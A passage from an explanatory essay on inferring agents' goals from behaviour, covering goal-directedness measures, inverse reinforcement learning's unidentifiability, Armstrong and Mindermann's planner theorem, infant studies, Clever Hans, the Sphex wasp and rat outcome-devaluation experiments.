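where n is the number of options and the average is over what the mouse really does. Setting β to ln 2 predicts the 80 per cent correctly. The average log probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the most that a single choice between two options allows. So would a mouse that always ran away from it, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as much.

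A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time. It scores 0 because assuming that it wants cheese does not help predict its movements. If we follow Shah's recipe and let its goal be about its own movements, it scores 0.69, because it always turns left. Since any policy without randomness can get the maximum score for a goal about its own actions, MacDermott and colleagues measure goals over the results of actions, such as whether the mouse ends up with the cheese. They mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative, although Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had proved that a preference for simplicity cannot by itself reveal what an error-prone agent wants.

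They tested the measure in a four-by-ten grid, where an agent has to walk past a cliff to a goal square while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. As they made the agent move at random more often, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the agent still behaved optimally, but its score for that goal fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. The score stayed high when they searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than its actual goal did.

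The measure also depends on where the system spends its time. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they take different first steps that lead to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment and watching how the system responds might separate its real goals from ones that only happen to fit its behaviour.

### Missing cheese and rival mice

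In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. In one example, the mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese. No route is better than another for finding cheese, so a mouse desperately searching for it looks the same as one moving at random. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

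MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in a grid without cheese, so a mouse that scores zero there may still be after cheese. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A grid without cheese provides no evidence either way, so zero is a reasonable score. The example is still a good reason not to treat a low score as proof that a system is indifferent to a goal.

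Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or store it for later. We could offer it a different cheese, or one it couldn't eat until tomorrow, but for every pair of goals an experiment distinguishes, someone can describe a more detailed pair that it doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues make the problem more precise by proving that if the mouse's choices affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, its score for cheese will be at least as high as its score for relieving hunger, even if it cares only about hunger.

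Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. Both mice can smell the cheese and watch each other. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may be wondering the same about it. The usual method assumes a single agent in surroundings that don't react to it in this way. Game-theoretic methods can handle two mice, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This serious practical limit affects any attempt to predict competing agents from what they want. An observer could still hold one mouse's policy fixed, treat it as part of the surroundings, and measure the other, though the score would apply only to play against that opponent.

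They doubt that looking inside a system will help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment only weakly supports such a broad claim, because both tasks were sorting points into groups, which hardly involves pursuing a goal, and a better program might have found a difference.

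### Does it matter that the answer depends on the observer?

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) accepts that observers have this much freedom and studies what follows. It describes a system by its whole policy. The observer imagines an environment for the system, with a signal that marks success. This environment needn't resemble the real one, because it represents the beliefs and goals the observer attributes to the system. The system counts as rational if no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding there at least once. McGregor and colleagues let beliefs and goals vary together because, as the philosopher Daniel Hausman had argued, choices don't reveal preferences unless we know what the chooser believes.

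Every policy can be proved rational in the sense that it is a best policy for some imagined environment. If nothing a system does could affect its chance of success, every policy is equally good. Any policy without randomness is also the only best policy for some imagined environment. For example, an observer can suppose that a wind-up toy believes any departure from its actual movements would permanently destroy its chance of success. A toy that tosses coins to choose its movements can't be the only best one, because a toy that always acted as if the coin had landed heads would do just as well.

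Requiring beliefs to stay consistent over time doesn't exclude any behaviour either. If a policy is rational now, then after the next step it is still rational for an updated version of the same beliefs and goal. Oddly, after this update the system has to reason as if it hasn't yet succeeded. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that it has already succeeded, but can't check. Pressing A would bring a second success if it has, while pressing B would bring a first success if it hasn't. The agent should press B, because only B can affect whether it succeeds at least once.

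McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that their results call into question whether the method of Orseau and colleagues can distinguish agents from non-agents. The results show that an observer who allows every combination of beliefs and goals will find one that fits the behaviour. But one explanation that fits can be much less probable than another, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't rank explanations. They doubt that it would often be useful to say that a real system believes it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that a way to rank explanations will come from considering limits on a system's memory and computing power.

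Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a stricter condition. An observer must be able to interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs that change according to Bayes' rule, and its outputs as the best ones given those beliefs and some goal. The beliefs can still be false, but the machine's workings limit which ones the observer can ascribe. The observer has to know those workings, so behaviour alone isn't enough to apply this condition.

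Abel and colleagues conclude that whether something is an agent always depends on a frame of reference. They argue that each of the four conditions they use to define an agent requires a choice by the observer.

- An agent has a boundary. When someone feels their way with a stick, we could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- It is the source of its actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't, but the answer can depend on which causes we include in our model.
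- It has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing just that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- It adapts to what happens. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if we require the rule itself to change.

They call these choices arbitrary, but leave open whether some frames are more defensible than others. Their argument is informal, and they haven't defined a frame mathematically. The comparison with physics is useful but incomplete. Observers on a train and on the platform measure different speeds for a passenger, but each can calculate the other's answer from their own, and they agree about whether the train hits something on the track. Nobody has worked out similar rules for translating between frames for agency.

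Observers can still be wrong about whether something is an agent. If they couldn't, dependence on the observer would be a serious defect. In the run where the triangle changed course, an observer who allowed only fixed goals would have called it a device, while one who allowed goals to change would have called it an agent. The second observer's assumptions made the triangle's actual moves far more probable, which is a good reason for the first to adopt them. Someone who says that the twitching robot wants exactly the twitches it makes can't win this kind of comparison, because they can't say what the robot wants until they know what it does.

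## Whether goals can be told apart from the skill with which they are pursued

Even if an observer rules out trivial goals, such as a robot wanting to make exactly the twitches it makes, it can still be hard to separate an agent's goals from its skill. When a mouse keeps ending up in the same dead end, it may want to be there, or it may want to be somewhere else and be bad at mazes. The observer sees only where the mouse runs, which depends on both.

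### Working backwards to a reward function

The usual way to infer goals avoids this problem by assuming that the agent is good at pursuing them. Inverse reinforcement learning takes an agent's environment and policy and looks for reward functions that make this policy the best one available. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and noted that a large set of reward functions usually fits the same policy.

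Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's main theorem. A policy π is the best one for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state if the agent follows its policy, and P_a is the same table if it takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The formula means that the agent could never increase this expected reward by departing from its policy for one step.

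Suppose that a mouse at a junction can enter an arm with cheese, an arm with bread or an empty arm, and that a door then shuts behind it. It always goes to the cheese. The inequalities tell us only that cheese is worth at least as much to it as bread or an empty arm. Values of 10 for cheese, 1 for bread and 0 for the empty arm fit, but so do these:

- 20, 2 and 0, or 15, 6 and 5. These change only the unit and the zero point, so they would never make the mouse act differently. Amin and Singh remove this ambiguity by rescaling every reward function to run from 0 to 1.
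- 10, 9 and 0. This mouse likes bread nearly as much as cheese, and another maze would reveal it. Offered either bread or an arm that contains cheese half the time and is otherwise empty, it would take the bread. A mouse that values bread at 1 would take the gamble.
- 0, 0 and 0. A mouse that cares about nothing may as well run to the cheese. No experiment can rule this out.

An experimenter can halve the possible range for the value of bread with each choice by changing the odds of the gamble, so seven choices determine it to within 1 per cent of the value of cheese. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can build any maze from the same states can learn the whole reward function, apart from its unit and zero point, from a small number of mazes.

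Economists have studied the same problem separately. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two fields and describe another ambiguity, which arises when rewards can depend on actions. Choose any number h(s) for each state s, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

summing over the possible next states s′. This never changes which policy is best. If γ is close to 1, for example, we could pay the mouse 5 for entering a corridor and charge it 5 for leaving, and it would have no reason to change its route. But if the corridor door later jams, a mouse with the new reward function will keep pushing at it, because it gets 5 for every attempt and never has to pay for leaving. The two reward functions agree about everything the mouse did in the old maze and disagree about what it will do in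 the new one.

Rawat and Rust also compare how many numbers an observer is trying to infer with how many the agent's policy provides. With ten states and three actions, a policy provides 20 independent numbers. By their count, the agent's rewards, its beliefs about what its actions lead to, and its discount factor γ add up to 321 numbers.

### Separating the planner from the reward

More mazes help only because we assume the mouse always does what is best for it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

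They make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Even so, they prove the following.

*Theorem 1. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.*

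To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. The second part is true by definition, since a planner can produce a policy only if it returns that policy for some reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it means that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. It rules out only planners that could not have produced the behaviour, whatever the reward function.

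Suppose Anna always picks cake over salad when she eats alone, but salad when she eats with her doctor. She may love cake and want her doctor's approval, or she may want to eat well but lack the willpower when nobody is watching. Both explanations are sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct three much stranger ones from any policy.

| Planner | Reward alone (cake, salad) | Reward with doctor (cake, salad) | What it says about Anna |
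|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | She wants nothing |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | She hates whatever she does |

The indifferent planner is the one from the proof. It ignores rewards and returns Anna's policy, so it is compatible with a reward of zero for everything.

The greedy planner, p_g, picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Shah's recipe gives Anna a reward function, R_π, that assigns 1 to whatever she does and 0 to anything else. The action she takes always has the highest reward, so p_g(R_π) = π.

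The third pair uses the negative of a planner, defined by −p(R) = p(−R). The anti-greedy planner −p_g therefore picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. If we also reverse the rewards, the two changes cancel out, so −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

The same behaviour makes Anna perfectly rational under the greedy pair and perfectly irrational under the anti-greedy pair, which is a serious problem for the behavioural criterion. Someone who, like some economists, treats utility as only a way to represent preferences could reply that there is no fact about Anna beyond her policy, but would then have no basis for saying that she sometimes makes mistakes.

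It also matters to anyone who wants to help Anna. Suppose a friend has to order for her and knows only that each dish is worth between −1 and 1 to her. If the friend orders cake, but Anna hates cake and loves salad, she loses 2. If the friend tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average, whichever dish she loves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which shows that no strategy can guarantee an average loss of less than half the worst possible loss.

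### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The strange pairs look contrived, so it is natural to hope that a preference for simple explanations will eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes one short instruction. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
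2. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the three strange pairs with a few more instructions.
3. The strange pairs are therefore almost as short as any compatible pair can be.
4. A sensible pair is probably longer, because it contains a lot of information about which of Anna's choices are mistakes and how bad they are.

Suppose the shortest program for Anna's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. The strange pairs might take 1,000,100 bits each, while a sensible account of her wants and weaknesses might take 2,000,000.

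The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to model this effect correctly for every product and every person. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which answer to a puzzle is rational when someone argues with them.

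Part of the argument doesn't depend on the fourth step. If (p, R) is a sensible pair, then (−p, −R) is compatible with the same policy and takes only two more minus signs to write. Simplicity therefore does little to distinguish someone who loves cake and is good at getting it from someone who hates cake and is extremely bad at avoiding it.

The length of a pair depends on the programming language it is written in, as with Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as a single 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the few operations they use, such as picking the highest number or changing a sign, are short to write. This seems fair, because only someone who already knew the right answer could design a language that made it short.

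### Would the argument also defeat physics?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws L acting on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. Some strange pairs of laws and initial conditions also produce E. The universe could have begun as a void, with a law that E then happens, or E itself could be the initial conditions, with laws that do nothing. Each pair is barely longer than the shortest program for E, but few people conclude that a preference for simplicity can't help physicists find the real laws.

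Kokotajlo traced the problem to the fourth step. The sensible pair is complicated, but a strange pair has to contain Anna's whole policy, which is complicated too. The shortest way to write down that policy may be to write down her real wants and biases. If those take a million bits, the pair with the indifferent planner takes the same million plus a hundred for the planner itself, so the sensible pair is shorter.

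This is a good objection, and Armstrong's answer only partly succeeds. He replied that a sensible pair produces both the policy and a detailed record of how far Anna falls short of her goals in each situation. A program that produces both should be longer than one that produces only the policy, unless some short calculation derives the record from the policy. Kokotajlo said that this assumed what was in dispute. Armstrong accepted that such a calculation might exist, but took the long failure to find one as evidence that it doesn't.

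They also disagreed about how similar the two cases are. Physicists who only want to predict events are like an observer who only wants to predict Anna, and any compatible pair predicts her perfectly. Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different. If the law is just "E happens", the answer is always that nothing would have changed.

But another participant in the discussion observed that the history of the universe shows the same laws acting on many different events. An observer sees Anna's planner acting on only one reward function, her own, and nobody can give her a different one and watch what she does. This seems to be the most important difference, and it explains why experiments help so much more in physics.

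Kokotajlo's objection doesn't solve the problem of the reversed pair either. The sensible pair may be a few bits shorter, but that advantage could depend on whether a language has a shorter word for "maximise" than for "minimise". He replied that any theory has a reversed version. In physics, the two versions make the same predictions and it matters little which we choose, but the choice matters to Anna's friend, who has to order either cake or salad.

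Perhaps the friend could ask her. People say things like "I'd be exercising now if I were more rational", and another participant suggested that such remarks might rule out the strange pairs. Armstrong answered that someone still has to decide whether a remark is true. Dennett had said much the same of the man under the tree.

### What infants assume

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions", which go beyond a preference for simple explanations and aren't learned from observation. Experiments with infants suggest what some of these assumptions are.

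In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues repeatedly showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. Then they took the barrier away. The infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. The straight path was new to the infants, so they weren't just reacting to novelty. Other infants who had first seen the circle jump when the barrier wasn't in its way showed no such difference.

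The infants seemed to assume that the circle still had the same goal and would take the shortest available route to it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, summarise this and later work by saying that infants could infer the surroundings, the action or the goal if they knew the other two. Gergely and colleagues thought the infants needed only to connect the action to the goal and the visible obstacles, not to credit the circle with beliefs.

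In 2017 Shari Liu and colleagues tested whether 10-month-olds could infer how much an agent wants something. An animated character jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one. To reach a second target, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. When it could reach either target easily, infants looked longer if it chose the first target, as though they had expected it to prefer the one it had worked harder for. The researchers found the same pattern when the character had to climb ramps or cross gaps, so the infants were probably responding to effort in general.

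If jumping the three barriers takes 1, 3 and 5 units of effort, the first target is worth between 1 and 3 units to the character and the second between 3 and 5. This calculation works only if the character plans competently. A character that judged heights badly, or lost its nerve at random, might refuse to jump a barrier even to reach something it wanted very much.

In 1999, Gergely Csibra and colleagues tested younger infants and found the effect of the missing barrier at nine months but not at six, although later experiments with other displays found similar expectations in six-month-olds. A related result on imitation is more doubtful. In 2002, György Gergely and colleagues reported that 14-month-olds were much more likely to copy an adult who switched on a lamp with her forehead if her hands had been free. They concluded that infants copied the odd method only when the adult seemed to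 have chosen it for a reason. Markus Paulus and colleagues ran five versions of the experiment in 2011 and found that imitation depended more on whether infants could match the movement to one they could make themselves. This weakens the imitation result, but it doesn't explain why infants in the barrier experiment looked longer at a familiar jump.

### How adults infer a goal from a path

Baker and colleagues turned the same assumption into a model of how adults infer goals. They call it inverse planning. An observer knows roughly how an efficient agent would pursue each possible goal, and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards:

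P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. As in MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β represents the agent's reliability. Here an action's value is higher if it leads to the goal at a lower cost.

As a simplified example, suppose an alien can go round the end of a wall or through a gap in it. Goal A is 12 steps away round the end and 13 through the gap. Goal B is 15 steps away round the end and 12 through the gap. The two goals are equally likely at first, and the alien goes round the end.

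If β is 1, the chance of going round is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 73 per cent for an alien heading for A, and 1/(1 + e³) = 5 per cent for one heading for B. Seeing the alien go round therefore raises the probability that it is heading for A from 50 per cent to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.05) = 94 per cent. If the wall had no gap, the alien would have to go round in either case, and the probability would stay at 50 per cent.

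The answer also depends on how competent the observer takes the alien to be:

| β | Goes round if heading for A | Goes round if heading for B | Probability of A after it goes round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 35% | 61% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 27% | 95% | 22% |

The last row describes an alien that prefers long routes, like the anti-greedy planner. Baker and colleagues exclude such agents in advance, which is why their model can get a useful answer from a single choice.

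In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a circle moving through a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, past a wall and towards one of three marked goals. The 99 animations differed in the position of one goal, whether the wall had a gap, and the path the circle took. Each animation stopped before the circle reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. When the circle went round a wall that had a gap, they gave a lower rating to the goal that was easier to reach through the gap, as in the example above.

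The experiment also compared several explanations for odd paths. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, and runs back the way she came. She may be erratic, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand. They built a model for each explanation. In the first, the agent has one fixed goal, so only noise can explain a detour. In the second, the goal can change, and in the third, the agent can have a subgoal on the way. A fourth model predicted that the circle was heading for whatever it had last moved towards.

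The second model fitted people's ratings best, with β at 2 and a 25 per cent chance of a new goal after each step. It followed their judgements closely, including their growing confidence as the path got longer. Participants were apparently more willing to suppose that the circle had changed goals than that it was bad at reaching a single one. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had already found in *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (2005) that a model of this kind could account for several of the infants' inferences.

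But the instructions encouraged participants to assume that the circles were rational, by telling them that the circles were members of an intelligent alien species and that each was moving towards a goal. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people infer goals when they take rationality for granted, but it provides little evidence about when they would stop doing so.

### Learning the mistakes along with the goals

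The agents in Baker and colleagues' model make random mistakes, while people often keep making the same one. Suppose that salad is worth 2 points more to Anna than cake, and that β is 1. The model then gives her a 12 per cent chance of taking cake on any one evening, and a chance of less than one in a billion of taking it ten times in a row. If she does keep taking cake, an observer who allows only for random mistakes will soon be sure that she prefers it, even if she prefers salad and gives in to the same temptation every evening.

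One solution is to describe particular biases and infer them together with the goals. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Owain Evans and colleagues did this in 2015 for people who plan only a short way ahead and for people who discount the future hyperbolically. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward worth u that is D days away has a present value of u/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience.

Suppose that cake gives Anna 6 points of pleasure at once, salad gives her 10 points of wellbeing the next day, and her discount rate k is 1. At the table, cake is worth 6 and salad 10/2 = 5, so she takes the cake. If she has to order a week ahead, cake is worth 6/8 = 0.75 and salad 10/9 = 1.11, so she orders the salad. An observer who knows about this bias can explain both choices with one set of wants. However, the observer has to assume that the reversal is a bias, because Anna might instead like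 planning healthy meals and eating unhealthy ones.

Rohin Shah and colleagues later tried to learn the planner with a neural network instead of listing biases beforehand. Because of Theorem 1, they needed a further assumption. In one version, they assumed that people are close to rational, so the network started as a nearly rational planner and adjusted from there. In another, they trained it on examples where they already knew the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this was a promising first attempt. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are less hopeful, arguing that the relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is too complex for any simple model to capture fully.

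Newer results identify rewards more precisely, but they all restrict the planner. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that an observer can recover an agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two sufficiently different environments. Their proof assumes that any mistakes the agent makes are random ones of the kind that β describes. An observer can also recover the rewards from one environment if the agent acts under two different discount factors.

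Rawat and Rust describe how economists assume they know an agent's beliefs, its discount factor, and its reward for one action in every state. They can then work out all the other rewards from the agent's choices. In a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. That is plausible for readers, but if the assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit every choice perfectly and still predict the wrong behaviour when circumstances change. Observers can also start from known goals and infer beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so economists have used the direction of their serves to estimate how likely the players think each serve is to succeed.

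*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes the assumption about skill most explicit. It considers several agents that pursue the same rewards imperfectly, with a declared limit on how far each falls short of the best possible result. Suppose that two mice with the same tastes are in a maze with three arms. One always goes to the arm with cheese, the other always goes to the arm with bread, and the third arm is empty. The values of the three arms add up to 1, and each mouse falls short by at most 0.2. Values of 0.7 for cheese, 0.2 for bread and 0.1 for the empty arm are then impossible, because the second mouse would fall short by 0.5. Values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 remain possible.

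Each new agent can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues proved that, if the agents' behaviour is varied enough, the set can shrink to rewards for which the ideal policy is the best, even if none of the agents comes close to that policy. But the declared limits have to be correct. If someone declares that the second mouse makes no mistakes when it does, the method will exclude the true rewards. A limit of 1 is safe but excludes nothing, because no mouse can fall short by more than that.

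## Experiments that separate goal pursuit from habit and cue-following

Methods for inferring a reward function assume that the agent is pursuing a goal. But a mouse's usual run to the cheese may be only a habit or a response to a smell, and watching more such runs won't show whether it is. An experimenter can find out by changing what the mouse believes its run will bring, or how much it wants the cheese, while keeping the look and smell of the maze the same.

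### A horse and a wasp

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, was showing the public a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission that included a circus manager looked for trickery and found none, and Hans could answer questions from strangers, not just from his owner.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his results in 1907, varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse Hans could see the questioner. The questioner held up a card with a number for Hans to tap out, sometimes without looking at it first. Hans could see the card either way. In other trials, he wore large blinkers that hid the questioner. Hans was right about nine times in ten or more when the questioner knew the answer and Hans could see them, but less than one time in ten when either condition failed.

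Pfungst found the explanation by watching the questioners. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the number they were waiting for, they straightened up a little, and he stopped. They were unaware of both movements. Pfungst later took the horse's place, tapping with his hand while visitors to his laboratory thought of a number, and nearly all of them revealed it in the same way.

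The horse Clever Hans wanted the bread and carrots he got for right answers, but his audience was wrong about what he knew. In Newell's terms, they credited him with knowing arithmetic, which predicted his hoof taps very well as long as every questioner knew the answer.

People have made the opposite mistake about the digger wasp *Sphex*. In a story that Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made famous, the wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, comes out and drags it inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. She will supposedly do this for ever, and one wasp did it forty times. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks thoughtful but is mechanical.

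*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre moved a wasp's cricket each time she went in to inspect her burrow, and she repeated the inspection forty times. But when he tried this on another colony of the same species, a wasp seized the cricket after two or three repetitions and took it straight in, and sooner or later her neighbours did the same. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and she gave up the inspection after four to seven repetitions. A popular science book of 1931 gave Fabre's story and the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, who seems to have taken the story from that book in 1963, left out the Peckhams' result, and philosophers and computer scientists copied his version for decades.

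In the largest study that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey up to 15 times for each of 31 wasps. Twelve went back down to inspect every time, ten stopped repeating the inspection, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. So some wasps do repeat the inspection many times, but the usual story is false of many others.

Moving the cricket is also a poor test of whether a wasp has a goal, because it doesn't change how much she wants the cricket in the burrow or what going down first achieves. Walter Teschner noticed in the 1950s that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round underground, so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey helped to stop it from getting stuck in the entrance. If a wasp needs the visit, she has a reason to make it every time, and stopping after four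 visits doesn't show that she understands what they are for.

### The belief and desire criteria

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria that an animal's action must meet before anyone explains it by beliefs and desires:

- **Belief:** the animal acts because it believes that the action brings about a certain outcome. If the action stops having that effect, and the animal has had a chance to find this out, it should act differently.
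- **Desire:** the animal acts because it wants that outcome. If it stops wanting the outcome, it should stop acting to get it.

Psychologists call an animal's behaviour goal-directed if it changes both when the action stops producing its outcome and when the animal stops wanting that outcome. The animal's surroundings have to stay the same during these tests, because a change in the cues could alter a habit too.

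In the 1980s Wayne Hershberger tested whether hungry chicks run towards food in order to reach it. He used a bowl that moved away twice as fast as a chick approached and came nearer twice as fast as the chick backed away. The chicks could eat only by walking away from the food, but they mostly kept chasing it. Their running appears to be a response to the sight of food rather than goal-directed behaviour, although it ordinarily takes them to the food.

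The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still reached the food about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that running towards food works. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied with the case of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming. The bird had come to peck at the signal, and the experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it did. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, and the pigeon started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials.

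The pigeon was responding to the connection between signal and food and ignoring the effect of its own pecks, so its pecking fails the belief criterion. The bird didn't just need more experience of holding back to notice that it worked better, because that experience is what restarted the pecking.

Allen and Bekoff also objected that these tests were too far removed from how animals naturally live. Heyes and Dickinson answered that evolution will have adapted even mindless reactions to natural conditions, so an experimenter has to create unnatural conditions to distinguish those reactions from goal pursuit. This seems right, and it explains why Hershberger had to make the food bowl move in a way that food normally doesn't.

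A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. Suppose hungry rats learn to press a lever for sugar water, and an experimenter then makes them thirsty instead of hungry. This should change how much they want the sugar water, so if they press as before, the pressing looks like a habit. Dickinson and Gerald Dawson found in the late 1980s that the switch does change how rats press, but only if they have previously drunk the sugar water and eaten food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, a rat presumably hasn't learned what sugar water is worth to it when it is thirsty. Making it thirsty then doesn't change its desire for sugar water, so it may press as before even if it is pursuing a goal.

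### Making the food worthless

Adams and Dickinson published the classic test of the desire criterion in 1981. Psychologists call it outcome devaluation, and it has three stages.

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. A different kind arrives in the same box from time to time, whatever they do.
2. The experimenters let each rat eat one of the two foods, with no pressing involved, and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Some rats come to dislike the food they used to work for, and the others come to dislike the free food.
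3. The rats get the lever back, but pressing it now delivers nothing.

The rats that had learned to dislike the food they worked for pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free food.

Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food from that box, so neither general sickness nor a dislike of the box can explain the difference between them. No food was given in the third stage because getting a pellet it disliked after each press would discourage even a rat acting from habit. This meant that no rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food it disliked.

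An older theory, which goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, holds that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, and that the rat learns nothing about the reward itself. If the rat later learns to associate the pellets with illness, it should still press the lever as much as before, because the link doesn't include the pellets. The rats in the 1981 experiment had apparently learned that pressing brings this food, and separately that this food is bad, and combined the two.

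Adams (1982) then showed that the same action can stop being goal-directed with practice. Some rats made 100 rewarded lever presses before the food was devalued by making them ill, and others made 500. After the devaluation, the rats with less practice pressed less, while those with more practice pressed about as much as rats with no aversion to the food. Someone watching the last day of training would have had no reason to suspect a difference, since both groups pressed the lever and ate the food.

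This is a behavioural test, because the experimenter only counts presses. The two groups' policies differ in what the rats do after an illness, so a strict defender of the behavioural criterion can accept the result without any theory of what goes on inside a rat. But the result also narrows down the possible theories, because a process that stores only "at the lever, press" can't produce the behaviour of the rats with less practice. Something in those rats has to carry information about which food the lever gives. Block's lookup table could produce the same behaviour with an entry for what to do after every possible illness, but a rat has had no chance to acquire such a table.

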